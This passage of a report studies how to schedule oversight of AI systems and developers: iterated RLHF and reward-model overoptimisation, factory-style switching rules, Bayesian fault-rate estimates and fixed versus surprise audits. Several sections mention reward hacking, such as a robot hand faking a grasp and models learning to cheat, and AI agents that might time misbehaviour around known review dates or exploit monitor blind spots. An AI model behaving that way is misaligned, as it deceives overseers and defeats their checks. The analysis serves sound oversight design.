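Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used their curve to estimate the value of rounds. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final quality rises by

βd log k

In the example above, a single round to d = 14.8 gives an improvement of 0.9. Two rounds over the same total distance give 3.0, and four give 5.0. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the first extra round adds the most. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for very short rounds, where the curve is no longer accurate.

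Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of feedback and training on a small language model with 410 million parameters, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In each round, the larger model compared answers to 1,000 prompts, and the language model then trained for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

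After one round, the true quality of the answers fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, every tested method of combining the comparisons kept it above that level, even at large KL divergences. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true quality shrank with each round, but most versions gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them.

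Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did best, though by the fourth round they had four times as much data as those trained only on the newest 1,000. Models trained only on the newest comparisons still did much better than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data, so fresh comparisons helped even without increasing the amount of data.

The other choice was which model to start each round from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest model, overoptimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and average quality did not rise above its starting level in the third or fourth. After a late review, the developer may therefore have to throw away the round, even if the next reward model is perfect. Saving snapshots limits how much training is lost. But restarting from the original every time limits how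 far the model can develop, and distances then don't add up as the formula assumes.

These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the limit of about three useful rounds applies to larger ones. Evidence from real people is scarcer. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training an agent that builds towers on request. The first used human feedback on 55,000 attempts. The paper leaves open how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

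### When to end a round

The distance d is the easiest limit to apply, since a developer can calculate it without asking anyone. In the 2022 experiments, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance. A developer might therefore find the peak with a small model and stop training a larger one before it reaches that distance. But the peak depends on the reward model and the training method, and a small change in the probabilities can alter behaviour greatly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve may not hold for models that can.

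Disagreement between reward models is a more direct warning sign. Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one of the models to train the assistant. The two models' scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. A developer could end the round at that point without collecting new human judgements. However, each reward model learns from only half the data, and two models trained on similar comparisons may make the same mistake, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

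*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also proposes combining several reward models to make training more cautious. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one when the models were small, though it helped more with larger ones. Choosing which questions people should judge next by how much the reward models disagree worked well at Google DeepMind, but Christiano and colleagues found that it made the results worse on some tasks.

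The most reliable test is to ask the reviewers again. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety. A stronger AI model stood in for the human expert. In one version, they paused training every 50 steps and had the expert score 100 new outputs. They continued training unless the average score had fallen significantly, in which case they collected feedback and revised the instructions for the AI grader that supplied the rewards.

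They needed these checks because the point at which quality began to fall varied greatly, even between runs with the same data. But over 500 steps the checks take 1,000 expert judgements, while the revised instructions were based on only ten. Most of the expert's effort went into checking whether the grader still worked and choosing between versions of it.

Better feedback can allow longer rounds. When Ye and Benton trained the grader on the expert's full written assessments, it was robust enough for them to update it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round. Developers may therefore need several fewer reviews later if reviewers explain their judgements.

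### Rewards that need no human judgement

For some tasks, a developer doesn't need these rounds. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and can do so for every output at any point in training. Ye and Benton credit such verifiable rewards with large improvements in mathematics and programming. Since the program doesn't have to predict anyone's preferences, its checks don't become less reliable just because the model has started to write differently.

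People still have to decide what the program should check. Lanchantin and colleagues removed problems that ask for a proof, because a program that compares final answers can't easily judge one. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can earn the reward by guessing, and machine-written problems, because the reference answers might be wrong. Such a check also doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a result was sound or whether the model cheated. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, other misbehaviour rose sharply as the model learned to cheat.

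For tasks without a correct answer, developers can have an AI model grade the outputs. Ye and Benton tested this on stories and research plans, with an AI model playing the human expert, and compared the results with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. A grader that was no stronger than the model in training and was never updated produced 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. Even these figures depended on the expert to find the best moment to stop training. When they regularly updated the grader using the expert's written feedback, stories reached about 80% with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and plans reached 100% with ten times fewer. Automated grading therefore greatly reduced the amount of expert feedback needed but did not replace it. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human experts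 may be less consistent than the model that played the expert.

More rounds or better graders won't correct the reviewers' own mistakes. In the simulated experiments, the stand-in for people was right by definition, but real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. If the same people judge the next round from the same camera angle, the new reward model will learn the same mistake.

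## Schedules that respond to earlier findings

A company can also base the date of its next review on earlier findings, returning sooner after a bad review and waiting longer after a series of good ones. Factories have used written rules for this for decades, and a company can use probability theory to estimate how much longer a good record allows it to wait. The main danger is that a company that reviews less often takes longer to notice when conditions change.

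### Switching rules from factories

The best-known rules come from MIL-STD-105E, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). Inspectors take a random sample from each lot, a batch of similar goods from the same production run, and accept the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. They switch between three levels of inspection:

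1. They start with normal inspection.
2. If they reject two lots out of any five in a row, they switch to tightened inspection, which has stricter limits.
3. After accepting five lots in a row under tightened inspection, they return to normal.
4. After accepting at least ten lots in a row under normal inspection, they may switch to reduced inspection, with smaller samples. The samples from those lots must also have contained few defects in total, and production must be steady.
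5. They return from reduced to normal inspection after one rejected lot, a borderline result or an interruption in production.
6. If they reject five lots during a period of tightened inspection, they stop accepting lots until the manufacturer has corrected the cause.

Two rejected lots are enough to tighten inspection, while relaxing it takes ten accepted lots. On average, inspectors switch to tightened inspection after 128 lots if 5% of lots fail, after about 13 if 20% fail, and after about four if half fail.

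The American military later withdrew the standard. Its successor, *MIL-STD-1916*, allows a return to normal inspection only if the manufacturer has also corrected the cause of the defects. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces the current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), back to the withdrawn military standard. The international standard now allows inspectors to skip some randomly chosen lots if both the producer and the product qualify. Harold Dodge introduced this method in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990).

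### A review policy for an AI agent

Suppose a company reads a random sample of an agent's outputs every two weeks, and a review fails if the sample contains more faults than the company allows. It could translate the factory rules as follows:

| Level | Time between reviews | When the company moves to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 weeks | At the start; after five passed weekly reviews, if it has corrected the cause; after a failed or borderline monthly review, or any change to the agent |
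| Tightened | 1 week | After two failed reviews out of any five in a row at the normal level |
| Reduced | 4 weeks | After ten passed reviews in a row with few minor faults, if the model, its tools and its use have not changed |
| Suspended | – | After five failed reviews during a period of weekly review |

The factory rules mainly change how strict an inspection is, while this policy changes when it happens. A company could do both. It should also apply the rules to each class of fault separately, as in the standard, so that a good record on clumsy answers does not lead to fewer checks for leaks of customer data.

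The condition about steady production is the hardest for an AI agent to meet. Ten fortnightly reviews take about five months, and the developer may replace the model before then. The standard is also unsuitable for very rare faults, since its plans cover acceptable defect rates of 0.01% or more. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the company should suspend it at once, without waiting for a second failed review.

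### How much a clean record is worth

Switching rules don't show how much risk remains. To estimate it, the company can start with a belief about the weekly rate of serious faults and update it after each review. A Beta distribution describes this belief with two numbers, which work like counts of earlier weeks with and without a serious fault. Beta(1, 19) corresponds to one week with a serious fault and 19 without, so the estimated chance of a serious fault is 1/20, or 5% a week.

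Each clean week adds one to the second number. After 20 clean weekly reviews the belief is Beta(1, 39), and the estimated fault rate has fallen to 1/40, or 2.5%. Under the square-root rule, halving the fault rate lengthens the best interval by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The company could therefore go from weekly reviews to one every ten days.

That is a small gain for almost five months without a fault, and the next one takes longer, because halving the estimate again requires another 40 clean weeks. If the company finds a fault right after the first 20 clean weeks, the belief becomes Beta(2, 39) and the estimate rises to 2/41, or 4.9%, which reverses nearly all of the earlier drop.

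The square-root rule needs only the average estimate of the fault rate, because the expected harm is proportional to that rate. But after 20 clean weeks there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above 7.4%. For faults that do serious harm, the company may prefer to plan for a rate of 7.4%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a fault. If they have a 50% chance of finding a fault from the past week, and never look at that week again, a clean review counts for about half a clean week. After 20 such reviews the estimate is 3.4% instead of 2.5%, and the interval between reviews grows by a factor of only 1.2. If half of the original 5% comes from faults that reviewers can never recognise, the true total stays above 2.5% however many reviews find nothing.

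Reviews may also be so similar that 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious limits for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits those beliefs.

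To illustrate the method, suppose that reviews are independent and a company is 90% confident that the weekly fault rate is at most 1%. It wants to show that the rate is at most 5%. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1% with 90% probability and just over 5% otherwise. After twenty weeks without a fault, the company's confidence that the rate is at most 5% rises only from 90% to 95%.

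### New versions and old evidence

A clean record applies to one system in one setting. Engineers have long used the failure history of older machines to assess new ones, but *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is harder for software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites work that treats replacing a system in a familiar setting as the same kind of problem as moving a familiar system to a new setting. For an AI agent, the first case would be a new model version and the second a new group of customers.

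One simple solution is to carry over only part of the record. If the company counts a quarter of the 20 clean weeks towards the new version, the estimate goes back up to 1/25, or 4%, and the interval falls from ten days to just under eight. The quarter is a matter of judgement. New tools may justify cutting the record further than a new version would, because the agent has no record with actions it could not take before.

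Old evidence can also lose value gradually. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) describes a method for ammunition factories that multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.8 after each lot, so a record never counts for more than five lots, however long it is. If the company in the example multiplied its earned evidence by 0.95 each week, a clean record would never count for more than 20 weeks. The estimate would stay above 2.5% and the interval below ten days.

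This matters when the fault rate rises suddenly. Suppose the weekly fault rate jumps to 20% after a clean year, and the company still reviews every week and finds every fault. The estimate takes about 62 weeks to reach even 10% if all evidence keeps its full weight, and about 26 with the fading record. The factory rule would usually tighten inspection sooner, after 13 weeks on average, because it counts only the last five reviews. A company can therefore use the estimate to decide how far to relax its schedule and a simple rule about recent failures to decide when to tighten it.

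### Returning sooner after a doubtful result

A result can be worrying without being bad enough to trigger an alarm. *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (Reynolds, Amin and colleagues, 1988) proposes that factories tracking the average of regular samples take the next sample soon if the latest one shows some sign of change, and later if it doesn't.

In the earlier example of a test every 30 days at the 1% level, the company takes 66 days on average to detect a deterioration of two standard errors. Suppose it instead waits only 6 days after a result in the worst 25% expected by chance, and 38 days after any other result. If the system hasn't deteriorated, the company still holds a review every 30 days on average, and each review has the same 1% risk of a false alarm because it tests only a new sample. After a deterioration, however, most results that don't raise the alarm are still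 bad enough to bring the next review forward, so the average time to detection falls to 36 days.

The method does slightly worse when a change is so large that any single review would reveal it. Such a change usually begins during one of the long intervals, so it takes about 18 days to find instead of 15. Amin and Miller (1993), in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals*, likewise report that theoretical studies favour variable intervals for all but very large changes.

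If a company expects the fault rate to rise, as it may when more teams start using an agent, it should shorten its intervals without waiting for a bad result. Under the square-root rule, if the fault rate doubles every three months, the intervals should halve every six. An interval of 20 days would fall to 14 after three months and 10 after six. If most faults appear soon after a release, the company should instead start with short intervals and lengthen them as the rate falls.

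### Reviews called by automated warnings

An automated monitor can trigger an early review at any time, as with the off-cycle reviews in company policies. How much this helps depends on which faults the monitor finds. In the earlier example with monthly reviews, half of all faults were easy to find (p = 0.9) and half were hard (p = 0.1), and the average delay was 152 days. Suppose the company adds a monitor that flags half of all faults immediately and shows reviewers where to look, so they find those faults at once.

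| Faults that the monitor flags | Average delay for all faults |
|---|---|
| None | 152 days |
| The easy half | 143 days |
| A random half | 76 days |
| The hard half | 9 days |

All three monitors flag 50% of faults, but the one that misses the same faults as the reviewers is almost useless. A company that knows only its monitor's overall detection rate can't tell which of the three kinds it has.

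Engineers have a similar problem with safety systems that run several different programs in parallel, in the hope that the programs won't all fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that such programs fail independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, they find clear evidence that using different programs helps, but no agreement on how much. The same difficulty is likely if a company uses closely related AI models both to monitor an agent and to help review its logs, though neither paper is about AI monitors.

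The company should not treat a lack of warnings from a monitor as a series of clean reviews. If the monitor flags only easy faults and the company moves from 30-day to 60-day reviews because it sees no warnings, the average delay in finding a hard fault doubles from 285 to 570 days. Frequent warnings can also delay finding hard faults by taking up time set aside for regular reviews. A company can prevent this by reserving some of its reviewers' time for reviews not prompted by warnings.

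### What a company stops learning when it reviews less

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyses an overseer that learns only by monitoring. In the paper's model, a system switches at random between a safe and a risky state, and faults occur only in the risky state. The overseer can't see which state the system is in. It chooses a level of monitoring m between 0 and 1, at a cost proportional to m, and has a chance m of catching and stopping each fault. Missed faults do damage, and the overseer never learns of them.

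When the overseer catches a fault, they know that the system is in the risky state. As long as they catch none, the probability q that it is in that state changes at the rate

a(1 − q) − bq − kmq(1 − q)

where a is the rate at which a safe system becomes risky, b is the rate at which a risky one becomes safe, and k is the rate of faults in the risky state. The last term is what the overseer learns from finding nothing. Without monitoring (m = 0) this term disappears, and q drifts back to a/(a + b), the share of time that the system is risky in the long run.

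Suppose each state lasts a month on average, the risky state produces four faults a month, each missed fault costs $10,000, and full monitoring costs $15,000 a month. The system is risky half the time, so without monitoring the faults would cost $20,000 a month. An overseer who ignores all findings should therefore monitor fully.

A short-sighted overseer updates q and monitors fully only while q is above 37.5%, where the expected damage is greater than the cost of monitoring. After a quiet period, q falls to that level, and the overseer cuts monitoring to about 27%, just enough to keep q from rising again. But at q = 37.5%, the missed faults cost exactly as much as the overseer saves by monitoring less. The overseer therefore gains nothing from the data, and the average loss is still $15,000 a month.

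Che and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Less monitoring would save money if q were lower, but q never falls that far under the short-sighted overseer, who cuts back as soon as monitoring costs more than it immediately saves. The best policy is to accept a short-term loss to learn more. If the overseer in the example monitors fully until q reaches about 28%, and then monitors at about 55%, the average loss falls to about $14,200 a month.

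The gain is modest, and it exists only when the fault rate is intermediate. If faults are rare enough, the best policy is to eventually stop monitoring, and if they are frequent enough, it is to always monitor fully. In both cases, an overseer who ignores the findings does equally well in the long run. The model also assumes that the overseer knows all the rates, which is seldom true for AI systems.

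The assumption that missed faults never come to light also matters. Che and colleagues show that if some faults emerge without monitoring, for example through complaints, even a short-sighted overseer can benefit from the data. Complete logs help in a similar way. A company that reviews its logs less often still gets the same information later, as long as it eventually reads the same share of them. If it reads a smaller share, it loses some of that information for good.

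The same reasoning applies to a team that divides its time among several agents. If it always reviews the agent that looks most dangerous, it may never return to one that once looked safe. Che and colleagues suggest giving each agent a priority equal to the highest monitoring cost at which checking it would still be worthwhile, including the value of what the team would learn. The priority of an agent that looked safe rises while nobody checks it, because it may have become risky in the meantime. This method is not always optimal, but the priorities are much easier to calculate than the best policy for all agents together.

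Boarnet and Powell used simulations to measure the harm from skipping tests. Under one common plan, a factory tests every lot until six in a row have passed, then tests each lot with a probability of 10% until one fails. When quality was good and stable, the plan reduced testing by 87% and did no harm, because there were no bad lots to miss. When quality varied erratically from lot to lot, the share of bad lots that the factory accepted rose from 30% to 80%. When quality drifted over time with some random variation, the share rose only from 16% to 20%, and the factory ran 37% fewer tests.

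Their own method sets the chance of skipping a lot from the fading record and the customer's limit on risk. Its stricter version did better when quality drifted, accepting 17% of bad lots with 23% fewer tests. But it accepted 71% of bad lots when quality was erratic, because recent lots did not help predict the next one. An agent whose failures depend on what customers happen to ask may be closer to the erratic case. Boarnet and Powell advise against skipping any tests if accepting more bad lots could seriously harm users.

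### Why adaptive dates gain little in bandit problems

Responsive schedules can help when conditions change, because a bad result may mean that something went wrong recently, and checking again soon can limit the damage. Gao and colleagues found that adaptive review dates gain little in bandit problems, but their theorem assumes that each option's average result stays the same, so an overseer learns little from the results about when to look next.

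The theorem also fixes the number of rounds and counts only the losses from choosing worse options, so it leaves out the time spent on unnecessary reviews. Even if the fault rate is constant, 20 clean weeks justify a longer interval because longer intervals save reviewers' time. A company that compares two stable configurations can therefore set its review dates in advance. For an agent in use, it should schedule the next review sooner after bad results and set a maximum interval that good results cannot extend.

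## Predictable and unpredictable review dates

The schedules discussed so far mostly deal with faults that begin regardless of when the next review is due. But people under review may know the timetable and adapt to it. A company could skip expensive safety checks for most of the year and resume them shortly before its annual audit. A schedule then has to deter faults as well as detect them, and the best dates for deterrence are often not the best for detection.

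### When cutting corners pays

Suppose a developer gains g a day by cutting corners, for example by leaving its riskiest agents unmonitored, and loses 100g if a reviewer finds out. Surprise reviews are equally likely on every day and reveal any corner-cutting that day. If they take place once in N days on average, the developer gains g for each day it cuts corners but faces an expected loss of 100g/N. Cutting corners therefore brings no net gain on average if N is at most 100. If reviewers notice the problem only half the time, N must be at most 50.

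A developer that knows the review dates can stop cutting corners before each review. If reviews take place every 100 days, it can cut corners for 99 days, comply on the 100th and never get caught. Even with reviews every ten days, it can cut corners on nine days out of ten.

Known reviews can work as well as surprise ones if cutting corners leaves traces that reviewers always find. The developer can then gain at most 100g between two reviews and then loses 100g, so known reviews every 100 days are enough to deter it. But if the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the developer can cut corners for the first 70 days and comply for the last 30. Known reviews would then have to happen every 30 days, while surprise reviews could stay at one in 100 days. Keeping complete logs for the whole interval is therefore an alternative to surprise if the developer can't alter them.

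Surprise reviews take longer to find ordinary faults because their intervals are uneven. If reviews catch every fault present and come at random times at a constant average rate, the average delay in finding a persistent fault is twice as long as with fixed dates. With one review every 100 days on average, the average delay would be 100 days instead of 50, and one gap in 20 between surprise reviews would last more than 300 days.

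### Reviews for information and reviews for incentives

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, analyse this conflict for a regulator and a firm. The firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random moments. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely. The public can't see quality, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. An inspection reveals the firm's quality to everyone. The regulator imposes no fines and commits to an inspection plan in advance.

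Effort today helps the firm only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. Let v be the average number of random changes a year, r the firm's annual discount rate and k the cost of effort, as a share of the income that a perfect reputation brings. If T is the time in years until the next inspection, the firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment, the average value of

e^(−(r + v)T)

is at least q = k(r + v)/v. The exponential combines the firm's impatience with the chance that no random change wipes out the effect of its effort before the inspection.

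With fixed dates, this incentive is weakest right after an inspection and then grows, so for most of the interval it is stronger than necessary. Inspections at a constant random rate keep it at exactly the required level. With one change a year on average, a discount rate of 10% and k = 0.2, q is 0.22. Fixed inspections must then occur at least every 16.5 months, while random ones can be 3.2 years apart on average. A regulator that cares only about incentives should therefore inspect at random.

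A regulator may also inspect to gather information, for instance to help parents choose a better school. If that is the main purpose, fixed dates are best. Random dates sometimes put an inspection so soon after the last one that it reveals little, because quality has probably not changed, and sometimes leave a long period of uncertainty.

When both purposes matter, the best policy can be a mixture. Each inspection is followed by a period without inspections. When this period ends, the regulator inspects with a certain probability. If it doesn't, the next inspection comes at a random time, with a constant rate. In the example, a one-year period without inspections requires a 57% chance of inspection when it ends. The firm still makes an effort during that year because the effect on quality may last until the year ends. If quality could change from one day to the next, the firm could put off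 the effort until the year was nearly over.

Cheap inspections favour fixed dates, because a regulator that wants information will then inspect often enough to give the firm sufficient incentive to make an effort. Random dates become more attractive if inspections are expensive or the effort is burdensome for the firm. Limited fines also favour fixed dates, because they supply some of the incentive that random dates would otherwise provide.

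In practice, some inspections are scheduled and others are random. Varas and colleagues mention that American aircraft undergo certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, where finding a hazard matters most. They also cite a natural experiment in the United States in which random workplace safety inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% compared with uninspected firms.

### Preventing failures and seeking breakthroughs

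The best timing also depends on the goal of the work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that random inspections give better incentives when someone has to avoid a breakdown, and fixed ones when they have to achieve a breakthrough. This result assumes that the reviewer can commit to an inspection plan.

The reason is how long the project lasts. Suppose a review reveals any earlier shirking, and the reviewer then ends the project. The project can also end on its own, through a success, which hard work makes more likely, or an accident, which shirking makes more likely. A review threatens a shirker only if the project is still running when the review takes place.

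If the main task is to prevent accidents, a shirker expects the project to end sooner than an honest worker does. Suppose that a punishment after t years has a weight of e^(−2t) for the shirker, while the cost of a review after t years has a weight of e^(−t) for the reviewer, who expects honest work. Replacing a review fixed at 12 months with an even chance of one at six or 18 months keeps the average date the same, but raises the threat to the shirker by 54% and the expected cost of the review by only 13%. In economists' terms, the shirker is more averse to uncertainty about the date of punishment than the reviewer is to uncertainty about the date of the cost.

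In the search for a breakthrough, honest work ends the project sooner and the two weights swap. Uncertainty about the review date then raises the threat by only 13% but the cost by 54%, so a fixed date is better.

A choice between only two dates would not work in practice, because if no review took place after six months, the shirker would know that the next year was safe. If reviews happen at random at a constant rate, the shirker can never tell that a coming period is safe.

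The argument is weaker if shirking doesn't always leave evidence. Someone who has just passed a review will then probably pass another a week later, so reviewers should space out their visits. This can make fixed dates best even for preventing accidents, unless shirking makes accidents much more likely. But if evidence soon disappears once honest work resumes, surprise becomes more valuable again, as in the example with 30-day logs.

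### When the party under review reports its own breaches

Achim and Knoepfle's own model adds self-reporting. A company always knows whether it is complying with a rule and reports this to an inspector, who can verify the report only through a costly inspection. The company's effort makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it. The inspector can impose penalties up to a limit and isn't bound to carry out an announced plan.

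In the best arrangement they find, the inspector visits at fixed intervals as long as the company reports that it complies. If the company reports a breach, it pays a fine at once and a further charge for as long as the breach lasts. Inspections stop during this time because the inspector already knows about the breach, and the interval starts again when the company returns to compliance. If an inspection uncovers a breach the company hid, the company receives the maximum penalty.

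The fine for a reported breach rises with the time since the last inspection or breach. Otherwise, a company that had just broken the rule might stay silent and hope to fix the breach before the next inspection.

The dates are fixed because the inspector, like the companies, is tempted to cheat. If companies comply and report honestly, every inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip visits. Nobody would notice a skipped visit if its date were secret. When the inspector skips a scheduled visit, the company notices and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a reason to go.

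An inspector who could commit to random visits would need far fewer inspections than one on a fixed schedule. Suppose random shocks to compliance occur once a year on average, full effort leads to compliance after 80% of them, the discount rate is 10%, and the maximum penalty equals 30 years of compliance costs. By Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, fixed inspections must then follow every two years of unbroken compliance, while random ones could take place once in about 12 years of compliance. Even allowing for breaches, which restart the two-year interval, the fixed schedule needs almost five times as many inspections.

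Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random visits credible. One is to have one organisation choose the dates and another carry out the inspections, as in German banking supervision. The organisation that chooses the dates then saves nothing by skipping a visit. The other is to inspect a fixed share of many companies every year and publish the results, so that anyone can count the visits.

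In an earlier version of the paper, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) note that the penalties could also be reputational harm, more paperwork or restricted access to resources. They use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger of self-reporting without enough oversight. By 2018 the American aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of the new model killed 346 people.

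### AI developers under audit

AI developers resemble the companies in these models. They know when audits are due, plan years ahead, and have money and reputations to lose. Some rules also require them to report their own failures. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the Illinois bill requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

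This combination of regular audits and self-reporting is close to Achim and Knoepfle's arrangement, but a developer doesn't always know whether it complies. Anthropic learned of its test incidents only when it searched old records. If the deadline for a report starts when a developer learns of an incident, a developer can avoid having to report by never searching its logs. Auditors should therefore check how thoroughly a developer looks for incidents, as well as whether it reports those it finds.

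Suspending all reviews after a reported breach would also be a mistake. The inspection model has only one rule to break, so the inspector learns everything from the report. But a real developer that reports a stolen AI model may also have neglected its monitoring. Reviewers can skip the checks whose results they already know, but they should keep the rest.

Information and incentives conflict sharply here. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. Governments and customers would therefore gain a lot from the information alone, which favours fixed dates. But reviews are expensive and a developer's practices can change quickly, which favours random dates.

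One solution is to announce some parts of an audit and not others. Varas and colleagues observe that professors use surprise quizzes for material that students can prepare at short notice, and announce exams that require sustained study. Similarly, a developer can switch on a monitor or clear a backlog of alerts in an afternoon, so reviewers should check these without warning. A fixed date does little harm when reviewers assess the evaluation team, because a developer can't build a competent one in the week before an audit.

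The distinction between breakdowns and breakthroughs supports the same conclusion. Keeping safeguards working mainly means preventing accidents, which favours surprise reviews. A funder of safety research is looking for breakthroughs and should prefer fixed milestones. However, that argument assumes that a failed review ends the project, and few reviewers of AI developers have that power.

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) shows why fear of an accident can fail to keep developers careful without inspections when accidents are rare. In the paper's model, a company receives a share of the value of its work, but nothing if carelessness causes harm. Suppose safety measures cost $1 million and the most valuable project is worth $100 million on average. If carelessness causes harm less than 1% of the time, the company will skip the measures even if it keeps the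 entire $100 million.

Random inspections solve this problem at moderate cost if the company also loses its payment when it fails one. With an expected payment of $20 million and a 0.1% chance of harm, a 4.9% chance of inspection is enough to make the safety measures worthwhile for the company. The threat of a review can therefore deter carelessness even when a catastrophe is too unlikely to do so. A critical report would not have this effect if it cost the developer nothing.

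### AI systems that might respond to the timetable

These models apply to an AI system itself only if it can know or guess when reviews happen and if later outcomes influence what it does now. Developers have to check both conditions for each system. An agent that starts every task without any memory or information about reviews can't time its behavior around them, but one that reads the company's email may learn that the audit is on the first Monday of the month.

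*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a US bill that is not law, counts some deception by AI models as a critical safety incident. The definition applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to produce such behaviour. The bill would make it reportable if a model deceived its developer in this way by timing its behaviour around reviews, but it is not evidence that models do this.

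The effect of reviews also depends on how much a system values later outcomes. With the figures used for Varas and colleagues' model, a firm makes no effort if the value it places on future income halves with less than nine weeks' delay, even if everyone can always see its quality. An AI agent might care only about its current task, which it finishes within hours. A review next month would then not deter it from misbehaving, but it would also have no reason to behave better just before the review. Its misbehaviour, like any other fault, would not depend on when reviews happen, so reviews on fixed dates would find it sooner on average than reviews on unpredictable dates.

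Random dates also don't help against a model that recognises a test by its content, since the test looks the same on any day. Reviewers can instead read logs of ordinary use. They can then keep the date fixed and choose the logs at random, so that any part of the interval may be reviewed. The American regulator of accounting firms does something similar, according to Varas and colleagues. It inspects each firm every year or every three years, depending on the firm's size, and examines a random sample of its past audits.

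A developer can test whether an agent behaves differently depending on when it expects a review. In a sandbox, the developer could give many copies of the agent the same tasks, tell half of them that a review will take place that day and the rest that the next one is three months away, and compare how often each group breaks a rule. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, about 2,300 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Finding no difference would be reassuring only for that version of the model, and only if the agents had noticed and believed the message.

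### The cost of surprise and a compromise

Surprise reviews are hard to organise when reviewers need more than a set of logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for deep, secure access to non-public information, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats such access as a design choice with security drawbacks. If arranging access takes two weeks, the developer gets two weeks' notice. Reviewers can then see how it operated before the notice only through evidence that lasts longer than two weeks.

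Evaluators who already work inside a company can avoid much of this delay. Charnock and colleagues favour such arrangements, and also cite as a precedent the US Food and Drug Administration's expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign factories.

Tests may also be worse when reviewers have little time to prepare. Suppose that announced reviews every 30 days detect a fault with probability 0.8, while unannounced reviews with the same average interval detect it with probability only 0.4. For a persistent fault whose behavior doesn't depend on the review dates, the expected delay before detection rises from 22.5 days to 75. Even half that drop in detection probability would matter, so tests that need long preparation are poorly suited to unannounced reviews.

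A reviewer with a limited budget may also avoid companies that are expensive to inspect. In a case study by Fallah and Jordan, companies differed only in the cost of inspecting them, and the best plan left many of the expensive ones uninspected. They warn that companies could exploit this by making themselves harder to monitor. A developer might do this by taking a long time to approve each request for access. Requiring a minimum number of reviews for every developer would remove this advantage.

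Reviewers can combine such a minimum with surprise visits. The table compares three schedules, each with about 7.7 reviews a year. It assumes perfect reviews and uses the earlier example of a developer that gains g a day by cutting corners and loses 100g if caught.

| Schedule | Average delay for a persistent fault | Longest gap | Deters a developer that hides its traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 47 days | 24 days | 47 days | No |
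| Random, every 47 days on average | 47 days | No limit | Yes |
| Fixed every 90 days, plus random every 100 days on average | 34 days | 90 days | Yes, but only just |

Under the combined schedule, reviewers find ordinary faults ten days later than under the fixed one, but a developer no longer gains by cutting corners. Compared with the purely random schedule, the combined one shortens the average delay and rules out very long gaps between reviews. Varas and colleagues derive a different mixture, which starts with a period without reviews after each review. This reduces the number of reviews needed when effort has lasting effects, but a developer would be tempted to use that period to switch off a monitor that it could switch on again in a minute.

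Fixed-date reviews can be more thorough than surprise visits. Evaluators can prepare demanding tests of a model for the fixed dates and use the surprise visits for short checks, such as whether the monitors are running and whether anyone has read last week's alerts. If evaluators notice cut corners during a short check only half the time, they have to make surprise visits every 50 days on average, instead of every 100, to deter the same developer.
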